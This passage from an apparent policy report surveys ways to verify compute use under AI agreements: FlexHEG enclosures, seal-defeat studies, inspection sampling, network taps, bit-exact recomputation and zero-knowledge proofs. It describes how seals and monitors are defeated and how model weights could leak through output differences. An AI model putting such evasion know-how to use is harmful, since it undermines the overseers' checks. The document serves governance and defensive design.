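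NIST certified a more recent card, the IBM 4770, at Level 4 in August 2023 (*Certificate #4558*, 2023). It did so under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, and scheduled all FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list after September 21, 2026. A verifier choosing hardware now should look for a certificate under the current version, though the move to the historical list doesn't mean that anyone has broken the card.

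In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on the market, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, though researchers had extracted a key from IBM's older 4758. The manufacturers publish little about their devices' protective features, so outsiders can't easily judge how strong those features are.

A Level 4 certificate is good evidence that a module can resist a thief or a dishonest employee, but weaker evidence that it can resist a state. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) covers sensitive but unclassified information and lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers. It also states that meeting its requirements is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

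The certified cards are also much easier to enclose than an AI server. They hold keys and perform cryptographic calculations, so a manufacturer can seal one for life and a customer can replace it if it fails.

### An enclosure for AI chips

The most detailed public plan for a larger enclosure is part of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal for AI chips that can prove they followed agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure enclosure containing an AI chip, its memory and other components, and a small "guarantee processor" that checks the chip's work. Tampering would make both chips erase their secrets, including the key for signing claims. Designers could also have the enclosure permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses in it.

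In their technical report on FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne suggest detecting tampering with a conductive mesh or radio waves, plus sensors for radiation, lasers, temperature and abnormal voltage. Several sensors could trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker couldn't defeat the enclosure by disabling just one. Each accelerator could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, and the verifier would investigate any that stopped sending it.

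The boundary could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or something larger. Larger enclosures are faster to design because they don't have to fit a particular chip so tightly. But they have more surface to protect, and a single breach exposes more GPUs.

Cooling is difficult for enclosures of every size. An NVIDIA B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave through the wall that keeps intruders out. If the wall runs between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through it. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam with no straight path through it, and the radio sensor would monitor the foam's shape. For liquid, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

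Repairs are probably a bigger obstacle, because it would be safest never to reopen an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. That is at most about 360 hardware problems in 864,000 chip-days, or one per 2,400 chip-days. At that rate, an enclosure with eight GPUs would have a problem about every 300 days, and a 72-GPU rack about every 33 days. Operators could fix some of these with a restart, but for a rack they would still need a plan to handle the rest.

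A sealed enclosure can include spare chips so that broken ones can be left inside. This is easier in a rack like NVIDIA's NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's grid of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between others. Alternatively, technicians can open the enclosure while an inspector watches.

The report doesn't price the enclosure, but it gives a rough guess of how much extra cost developers would accept for the whole FlexHEG system: 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from leaders. That budget would have to cover sensors, batteries, spare chips and lost cooling efficiency.

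Petrie and Aarne propose starting with a tamper-evident enclosure that companies could add to existing data centers within one to three years. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years, ideally followed by tests in which outside experts try to defeat the enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* agrees that the adaptation may take substantial work and warns that testing could be difficult without help from the companies that design AI chips.

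### How seals performed in tests

Seals are much cheaper than electronic enclosures, and there is far more evidence about how well they work. Most of it comes from a team led by Roger Johnston, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) summarized the team's results for 244 kinds of seal, from simple mechanical ones to electronic ones, whose prices differed by a factor of 10,000. The team defeated all of them by removing each seal and then putting back the original or a counterfeit without detection.

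One practiced person with low-tech tools needed a median of 43 seconds for the fastest attack on each seal. The median cost of tools and supplies was $5, and the median time to devise the attack was 12 minutes. Expensive seals were hardly better, since each additional dollar in price added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the attack time.

Seals with a role in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, were defeated too. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* reports that they made up about 19% of the 244. The team had already defeated every seal in an earlier set of 79, as *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* describes, and every seal in the larger study by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*.

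These figures make seals look somewhat worse than the evidence justifies. The team confirmed only 7% of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who use or inspect the seals, and another 7% in informal tests. For just over half, the users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own judgment. The attackers had also practiced, and many of the inspectors they had to fool probably hadn't been trained to recognize these particular attacks.

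The seals are also old, and later designs may be better. But the results are consistent enough that a verifier shouldn't trust a seal just because it is expensive, electronic or already in use at nuclear sites. It should ask who has tried to defeat that seal under the agreement's inspection procedure.

Johnston found that 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures. Most changed how people installed and inspected the seal rather than the seal itself. Four years earlier, Johnston and colleagues had complained that users almost never adopt such improvements.

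Johnston also identified a basic weakness in ordinary seals. They have to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the damage or install a fresh copy of the seal. Johnston's alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, holds information from the time it is installed and erases it when someone tampers with the seal. The intruder then has no evidence to hide and would have to restore information that no longer exists. Johnston's team built nearly two dozen prototypes. A FlexHEG enclosure that erases its signing key works on the same principle.

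### Inspections and broken seals

A seal provides evidence of tampering only if someone examines it. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, argues that a seal's effectiveness depends critically on its "use protocol", the procedures for handling it from purchase to disposal. Someone who can steal blank seals or alter the list of serial numbers may not need to defeat the seal on the rack.

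Inspectors also need to know what an attack looks like. Johnston recommends training them with samples of seals that someone has attacked, so that they can practice finding the traces. How much this matters becomes clear from the sampling calculation. If an owner has tampered with a share *q* of the racks, and an inspector notices the tampering on an affected rack with probability *d*, then *s* random inspections find at least one case with probability

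*P* = 1 − (1 − *q* × *d*)<sup>*s*</sup>

Suppose the owner has opened 10% of the racks and the inspector examines 100. The chance of catching the owner is 87% if the inspector notices one opened seal in five, and 18% if the inspector notices one in fifty. Both figures assume that the inspector's mistakes are independent.

Petrie and Aarne concede that some older seals are easy to beat, but think it would be hard to tamper with a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without detection. The Los Alamos results suggest that the seals would add little to that difficulty. Resealing 140 racks at 43 seconds each would take less than two hours, not counting the work inside them. Large-scale tampering is risky because an inspector, a camera or an employee might expose it.

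Nuclear safeguards show that an international body can run such inspections for decades. In 2023, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and spent 14,302 days in the field. The seals protected nuclear material, important equipment and the agency's own instruments. Wagman notes in *Field verifiable passive seals* that an inspector may return years after closing a container to check whether anyone has opened it.

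These numbers show that the work is feasible, but they don't measure how many tampered seals the inspectors missed. The agency also uses cameras and visits, so it doesn't rely on seals alone. Los Alamos National Laboratory likewise said of its own results that a defeated seal doesn't automatically mean the whole security program has failed.

The IAEA has also changed its seals and how it tests them. Inspectors can verify its new passive seal on site instead of sending it to headquarters, which had been a substantial cost, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A new sealing system must also pass a vulnerability assessment before deployment. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) recommends involving the assessors during the design, even though this costs more at the start, because a failure at the end can waste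 years of work. Designers of an AI enclosure could do the same, especially as they have little time to correct a failed design.

The workload of sealing AI chips would depend on how much hardware each seal encloses. With one seal on each rack of 72 chips, a site with 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 seals. With one on each eight-GPU server it would need 12,500, and with one on each chip it would need 100,000, nearly four times as many as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023. Inspectors could examine a sample, but they would also have to replace seals after repairs. A busy server may need to be opened within months, while a container of nuclear material can stay closed for years.

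A broken seal, even if a careless technician may have caused it, means the verifier no longer knows what has happened inside the enclosure since the last successful inspection. Under compute accounting, the verifier should treat the chip-hours from that period as unconfirmed. For a 72-GPU rack inspected 30 days earlier, that is 51,840 chip-hours. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second per GPU, the rack could have performed about 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in that time, and about 540 such racks could have performed 10<sup>26</sup>.

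One broken seal may therefore justify no more than an investigation and a laboratory examination of some of the chips, while several hundred would be serious even if the owner explained each one. Inspecting twice as often halves the amount of unconfirmed work. The agreement also needs a rule for missing equipment. Petrie and Aarne observe that an owner could tamper with a few devices and report them lost, so the verifier should count lost chips as possibly still running.

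### Better enclosures or more guards

Petrie and Aarne treat a secure enclosure as something engineers can develop, but don't claim that one exists yet. Based on public evidence, they consider the best current enclosures very difficult to defeat, but think states can probably do it. They can't estimate the resources an attacker would need for each additional device. This matters because a state that needs a laboratory and a week for every chip can't secretly convert 10,000 of them.

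Cankaya expects that nobody will achieve full protection against a highly capable adversary in the near future, "if ever", partly because the defender doesn't know everything the adversary can do. Cankaya therefore assumes physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or vetted guards from diverse backgrounds for as long as the verification system is in use. Guards or instruments would continuously watch the people who enter the data center, the building's perimeter and the cables of the verifier's sensors. Inspectors would check seals only occasionally, in random samples.

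The two positions overlap. Petrie and Aarne also want cameras and random inspections, and Cankaya's open research problems include a tamper-evident enclosure that manufacturers could mass-produce and fit to existing hardware. They disagree mainly about how long a verifier can wait. Cankaya wants a system that governments could deploy within weeks or months using proven technology, which rules out an enclosure that may need three years of development. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that governments can often make up for immature technology by granting more access, such as physical inspections.

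Cankaya's position is safer for an agreement between rival states in the next year or two, and Petrie and Aarne's own estimate of what states can do supports it. But guards are expensive, and the prover has to let them near its most valuable machines. They also can't easily accompany every chip from the factory or watch every small site. A good enclosure would reduce the number of guards a verifier needs and protect chips where it has none. Such enclosures may also become available without a treaty, since Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance to protect their model weights from theft.

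### Protecting the verifier's own instruments

A verifier could enclose its sensors well before anyone can enclose a whole AI server. A power meter or current probe is small, produces little heat and seldom needs repair, so it is much more like the devices IBM has protected since the 1990s than like a rack of GPUs.

The enclosure should contain the sensor, the electronics that digitize its signal, and the key that signs the readings. If a separate box signs the readings, an owner could alter the signal on the wire to that box. A sealed meter can also accurately measure the wrong thing, for example if the owner adds a second power cable that bypasses it. The seal or enclosure should therefore cover the point where the sensor meets the power cable, and inspectors still have to trace the wiring on both sides.

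Each signed reading should include a timestamp and a sequence number so the verifier can detect any gap. The verifier also has to decide how to treat a real power cut, and a battery inside the enclosure would help distinguish a power cut from an attempt to open the enclosure. Cankaya lists how to install and power the verifier's devices securely among the open questions.

The prover will worry that a sealed box it can't open may contain a hidden transmitter. Cankaya proposes letting both sides inspect the analog sensors that monitor for hidden transmissions, and making critical analog parts easy to swap, so that either side can send one to a laboratory at short notice. This could also work for power sensors, which are simple enough for both sides to understand. It is less convincing for the chip that signs the readings, because Cankaya doubts that inspection can establish trust in another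 country's chips.

### When to rely on an enclosure

A cloud provider checking a tenant doesn't need an enclosure, because the tenant can't reach the hardware. An operator that controls the software but uses another company's building can't reach the hardware either without that company's help. Inexpensive seals on the meters and server doors are still worth having in that second case, mainly to discourage the operator from bribing a technician.

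Enclosures and seals help most when a company owns the building and a domestic regulator is checking it. The regulator should assume that the company could defeat any single seal. It should use at least two different kinds, train its inspectors on seals that have been attacked, and inspect randomly chosen racks on unannounced visits. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to involve only a few trusted employees in tampering because anyone involved might report it, which limits how many machines it can alter. Under these conditions, an intact seal reasonably supports the claim that the hardware hasn't changed, and the regulator can put more weight on the meters and attestation reports that depend on it.

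No enclosure on the market is strong enough to be the root of trust against a state-backed owner. The state may be able to defeat the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that helps design it could introduce a subtle weakness. The verifier needs continuous monitoring by people and cameras that the owner doesn't control, with enclosures as an additional obstacle. If the owner refuses that access, an intact seal rules out little more than careless tampering.

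## Combining several roots of trust

None of the four candidates is strong enough alone against an owner with physical access, so designs for that case usually combine several. Differences in what each check relies on and how it can fail matter more than the number of checks. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that verifying AI will probably require hardware, cryptography and external measurement together, "each with different trust assumptions and failure modes".

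### When another layer helps

Two checks back each other up if either could catch a violation by itself and they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss a violation 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But one event might disable all three, for example if they rely on the same signing key and the owner steals it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If it has probability *c*, and each of *n* checks otherwise misses the violation with probability *m*, the chance that nothing catches the violation is

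*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*<sup>*n*</sup>

With *c* at 10%, three checks miss the violation 10.7% of the time, and adding a fourth lowers that only to 10.1%. Reducing *c* to 1% would lower the miss rate with three checks to 1.8%. An owner who wants to cheat will look for the shared weakness, so *c* may be much higher for cheating than for accidents.

Roots of trust can share weaknesses that are easy to overlook. If chips signed their telemetry with the key they use for attestation, one stolen key would let the owner falsify both the telemetry and the attestations. A current probe and a building meter measure different things, but if the same guard protects them, an owner who bribes the guard can reach both.

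In some combinations, the verifier needs every part to be correct, so the parts don't act as layers. The attestation reports from a server's GPU and main processor come from different companies, but a false report from either undermines the conclusion. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is almost 10%. If two independent checks of the same claim each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be 0.25%. A seal on a power meter likewise makes the meter more trustworthy but doesn't add a second measurement.

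Attestation and a building meter make a better pair. An owner with stolen signing keys can send false reports, but must still hide the electricity that the undeclared work uses. The pairing helps only with claims that both can test. A meter can't detect that the owner has substituted another model of the same size, so the verifier would rely on attestation alone to check which model ran.

Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of permitted jobs, about 3% of those jobs will have at least one flag. The verifier could investigate only jobs flagged by at least two checks, but would then miss violations that only one check can detect.

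### A guarantee processor beside each accelerator

FlexHEG's guarantee processor is much simpler than the accelerator that shares its sealed enclosure. It collects data about the accelerator's work, checks whether the work follows the agreed rules, and signs a certificate if it does. The check happens inside the enclosure, so the model and its data don't have to leave.

The guarantee processor needs data that the accelerator can't falsify. Petrie and Aarne consider reading the accelerator's memory, its instructions, its network traffic and its power use. For stronger guarantees, they propose an "interlock" design, in which everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read directly. Network cards already carry the traffic between servers, so a modified one could do this job. Customers can sometimes replace this card without the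 chipmaker's help, as Amazon is doing in its NVL72 racks.

The guarantee processor could also repeat some of the accelerator's calculations. NVIDIA's Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so checking the work of one unit would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

The verifier's trust finally rests on the guarantee processor and the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to make the processor more trustworthy:

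- Publish its design, then compare the design with physical scans of randomly selected chips.
- Use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure may make hidden changes easier to find.
- Install processors from three manufacturers and act on the majority result.

With majority voting, a single dishonest manufacturer can't produce a false certificate. But all three processors are in the same enclosure, so someone who opens it undetected may be able to tamper with them all.

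### Six layers, half of them human

Baker and colleagues combine a wider range of evidence in a framework of six layers, which they describe as largely independent. They based the framework on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and designed it for violations that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it provides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Protected records of the chip's activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy |
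| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements to compare with declared work | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
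| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented, so a verifier using several layers would have backups. They count FlexHEG as an example of the network-tap layer.

The layers may be less independent in practice. Taps and sensors collect different data, but the verifier needs trusted computers to analyze that data. If the verifier used the same computers for both, an owner who corrupted them could defeat both layers. Whistleblower programs and interviews also share a weakness, since both become less useful if the owner involves only a few loyal people.

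Human layers still add protection that more hardware can't, because an engineer can report a hidden training run even if a signing key has been stolen. If a violation requires 50 people and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With only five people, it falls to 10%. Technical checks could therefore make human ones more effective, because an owner who has to defeat several kinds of equipment probably needs more accomplices.

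### Attestation for a whole site

Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending attestation from individual chips to an entire data center. The operator would combine attestation with tamper-evident security cameras that outsiders can access, and with access controls that outsiders can verify. A company could then show, for example, that it was running a particular model with particular safeguards, without revealing the model's weights.

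The cameras and access records could show whether anyone has opened the server, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't. The four physical attacks described earlier generally require opening it, so with reliable cameras, an owner would have to tamper with the server without leaving evidence on the recording. But cameras don't help if a software flaw is enough to allow false reports, or if the chipmaker helps to produce them. Someone independent of the owner also has to maintain the cameras and review the recordings.

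This combination looks most useful to a domestic regulator that trusts the chipmaker. Aarne points out that companies could also benefit commercially by using it to reassure customers. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that using TEEs to verify AI workloads still needed research and development before governments could rely on it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current confidential computing typically doesn't suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Aarne adds that governments need precise standards before they can require such a system or agree on one.

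### Whether anyone can trust a rival's chips

Site-wide attestation and FlexHEG both require the verifier to trust a chip. That is difficult between rival states, because someone could alter the chip during design, manufacture or packaging.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available countermeasures and found that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and suggest that neutral authorities could carry them out. Cankaya is more pessimistic and cites researchers who altered a chip's behavior by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors, which a firmware update can't reverse. The researchers added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the change would have been hard to see even with an electron microscope.

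Nuclear arms control faces a similar problem. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but a full radiation measurement would reveal how the warhead works. Researchers have therefore worked on "information barriers" since the early 1990s, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. These devices process the secret measurement and display only a pass or fail. The owner must be sure that the device doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the result is correct.

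CIVET, one of these systems, runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS, which Sandia National Laboratories built around 2000, compares an object's radiation with a stored template. Its processor keeps the secret analysis physically separate from the part that communicates with the user. Sandia reused this processor in TRADS, which estimates the mass of plutonium in an object.

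None of these systems had become part of a nuclear weapons treaty by 2020. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020), in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, reported that the only radiation detector ever included in such a treaty was a simple neutron counter. Inspectors under the New START treaty used it to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear didn't exceed an agreed radiation level.

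Cankaya takes this history as evidence that rival states can't build complex electronics that both will trust. Cankaya quotes Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, who wrote in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* that there was "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. But lack of demand explains part of the outcome, because no treaty had allowed measurements to confirm that a warhead was present.

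Even so, the technical experience supports Cankaya's caution. Polack and colleagues found that trust is hard to establish in systems with microprocessors and large amounts of software, especially if some of the code is secret. Commercial detectors have also become harder to check as manufacturers have added wireless connections and smartphone interfaces. More than 20 years after TRIS, *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* still described mutual trust in the measuring system as a major challenge.

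Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using fewer electronics or none. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) demonstrated a method that uses neutrons and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition.

AI verification can't avoid electronics, because rerunning a model takes billions of calculations. Another approach from Polack and colleagues is easier to adapt. They divide a detector into simple modules that pass data in one direction, and let the two sides supply alternate modules. Each side then controls what enters and leaves the other's equipment, and can compare the inputs with the outputs without trusting the equipment itself.

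### Network taps and each side's own computers

Cankaya's design uses a similar division, so each side needs to trust only its own digital equipment. The process has six steps:

1. Network taps copy the data passing between the AI servers and the outside world. They send the verifier only hashes of these data, and the prover stores the data themselves.
2. The prover keeps a manifest, a record of which job produced which data.
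3. The verifier later picks a random sample of hashes and sends its choice over a one-way link.
4. The prover delivers the matching data to an isolated auditing room inside its own data center. The room contains three small computer clusters, which the prover, the verifier and a third party each supply separately.
5. Each cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, reruns the work, and checks whether it complied with the rules.
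6. The result leaves the room only if the clusters agree. When there is no violation, it can consist of nothing more than the hashes they checked.

A passive splitter, in which strands of glass fiber touch, sends the same light signal to two places. This lets the prover see everything that the verifier's tap sends out, recalculate the hashes, and confirm that the tap reveals nothing else. The prover's equipment also receives and retransmits the signal to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light itself. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which can confirm that the prover didn't change the hashes. The splitters contain no chips, so both sides can inspect them.

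The verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator that reruns the work. A small computer that the verifier does trust gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so the accelerator has to do the calculation instead of copying the answer. The small computer then compares the results. Such a computer can be simple enough to examine thoroughly. Cankaya cites an FPGA-based prototype, built for a related task, whose design took only 3,543 lines of code.

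One attack might still corrupt all three clusters if they contain the same flawed component or software library, so they need independent suppliers and as little shared code as possible. The taps also have to cover every connection, so the design still relies on guards and sensors to detect hidden cables and transmitters.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a tap on the connection between a data center and the outside world. Besides hashing the traffic, the tap replaces parts of the network messages that could conceal information. Some of the replacement values must be random. To prevent either side from controlling these values, the prover and the verifier each commit to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two.

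The tap makes the results of a hidden computation hard to send out, though it doesn't prevent the computation itself. The largest remaining gap is in the AI model's outputs. Rerunning a model may not reproduce its output exactly, so an owner that controlled all the outputs could hide information in the permitted differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 200,000 GPUs could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this the main problem to solve next. Exact recomputation could largely close the gap.

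Monitoring training is harder than monitoring inference. For inference, Cankaya would put the taps around groups of a few hundred accelerators, so that only low-volume traffic such as requests and answers crosses them. Training exchanges far more data among many more chips, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample its fastest internal links. Amodo is testing whether passive splitters work at those speeds.

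### Recomputing a sample of the work

Recomputation can show which model produced an answer because the answer depends on the model's weights. The verifier runs the declared model on the same input and checks whether the result matches. The power probe that Kimpson used can't show which model ran, because current mainly reflects the kind of operation, not the particular weights.

Slightly different models can produce the same text, so a match between texts could be misleading. Cankaya suggests also recording fingerprints of the numbers inside the model as it runs, since these are much more likely to differ.

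The strictest version of this check requires the verifier to reproduce the numbers exactly. This is difficult because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total rounds to 101. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software, and how many requests it handles together.

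Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are usually predictable. Two widely used inference programs, vLLM and HuggingFace Transformers, gave bit-for-bit identical results on repeated runs under the same conditions, even on different physical cards of the same type. The exception was some code for compressed models, in which parts of the GPU add their results in whatever order they finish.

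To reproduce a result, the verifier needs to know:

- the exact weights, including their number format
- the type of chip and how the prover divided the model among chips
- the software versions and any custom code
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chip processed together

If the model picks its words partly at random, the verifier also needs the random seed, a number that determines those choices. Of the four items in the list, only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the prover would have to record one extra number per forward pass. An earlier method that made results independent of batch size reduced throughput by about 20%, but Cankaya didn't need to do this.

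The verifier may not need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduces the results of four NVIDIA GPU models. Most of the tests covered separate parts of Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, but one covered a complete forward pass. The program isn't yet optimized for speed, so it could be too slow for large models. Random sampling would help because the verifier would rerun only a tiny share of the work.

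The records must also be complete, because a successful rerun doesn't rule out other work on the same chip. Taps can reveal undeclared data entering or leaving, and power meters can reveal undeclared activity. Baker and colleagues therefore combine recomputation with physical measurements in their sensor layer.

A prover that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright, but a rerun that gives a different answer only leads to an investigation.

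Cryptographic proofs, such as the zkSNARKs that Anthropic is working on, could eventually replace the auditing room, because the verifier would not need a computer inside the building. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes their computational overhead as the main obstacle.

Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Those 100 GPUs would be 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000. A model 100 times as large would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same result, if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests.

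These proofs don't yet match the original calculation exactly, because they use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. Cankaya hasn't established how much computation it would take to reproduce the rounding inside a proof.

### Comparing the designs

| | FlexHEG | Six layers | Taps and recomputation | Site-wide attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding it to existing data centers | Possible with add-on hardware | Easy for the human layers, harder for the others | Intended for existing hardware | Only if the chips support attestation |
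| Cost | Developers might accept 1–2% in typical cases | Depends on the layers chosen | Target below 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally below 1% | No published estimate from Aarne |
| Confidentiality | Only a certificate needs to leave | Varies by layer | Hashes and short verdicts leave the building | Can keep weights and code secret |
| Readiness in 2026 | Prototype for power measurement | Human layers could start soonest | Parts exist, but not the full system | Parts exist, but standards are lacking |
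| What the verifier still trusts | The guarantee processor and enclosure | Depends on the layer, with some overlap | Its own computers, the optical parts and the guards | The chipmakers, cameras and access controls |

The designs protect secrets in different ways. Cankaya's design lets the verifier's computers process model weights inside the prover's building. Even a leak of a few bits could matter, so the auditing room needs much stricter isolation than the rest of the data center. This isolation is more practical because the room may be as small as three server racks. Power sensors reveal less, and *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests that their lack of detail could be an advantage between countries that fear losing commercial secrets.

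Building FlexHEG into accelerators could give the strongest protection, but would take the longest. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that an integrated version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Add-on hardware would be quicker, but might be easier for an owner to separate from the accelerator.

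Cankaya's design could be ready sooner because engineers already use many of its parts. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They had not yet tested the design in hardware when they published it in June. Amodo is developing a pilot recomputation system with network taps, and Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a recomputation prototype at the May workshop. Neither is a full system that experts have tried to defeat in a working data center.

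Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that owners could probably circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers made substantial progress. The 2026 work has made recomputation more credible, but hasn't yet shown that the taps, auditing room and physical monitoring work together. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a publicly funded research program, which could pay for a trial of all three together.

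An agreement between rival states that took effect in 2027 would probably have to start with inspectors, guards, whistleblower programs, intelligence, and power meters where inspectors could protect them. The parties could add taps and recomputation for inference once a trial had succeeded. They shouldn't wait for a chip that both sides trust, because three decades of work on much simpler devices for confirming warheads haven't produced one that a treaty relies on.
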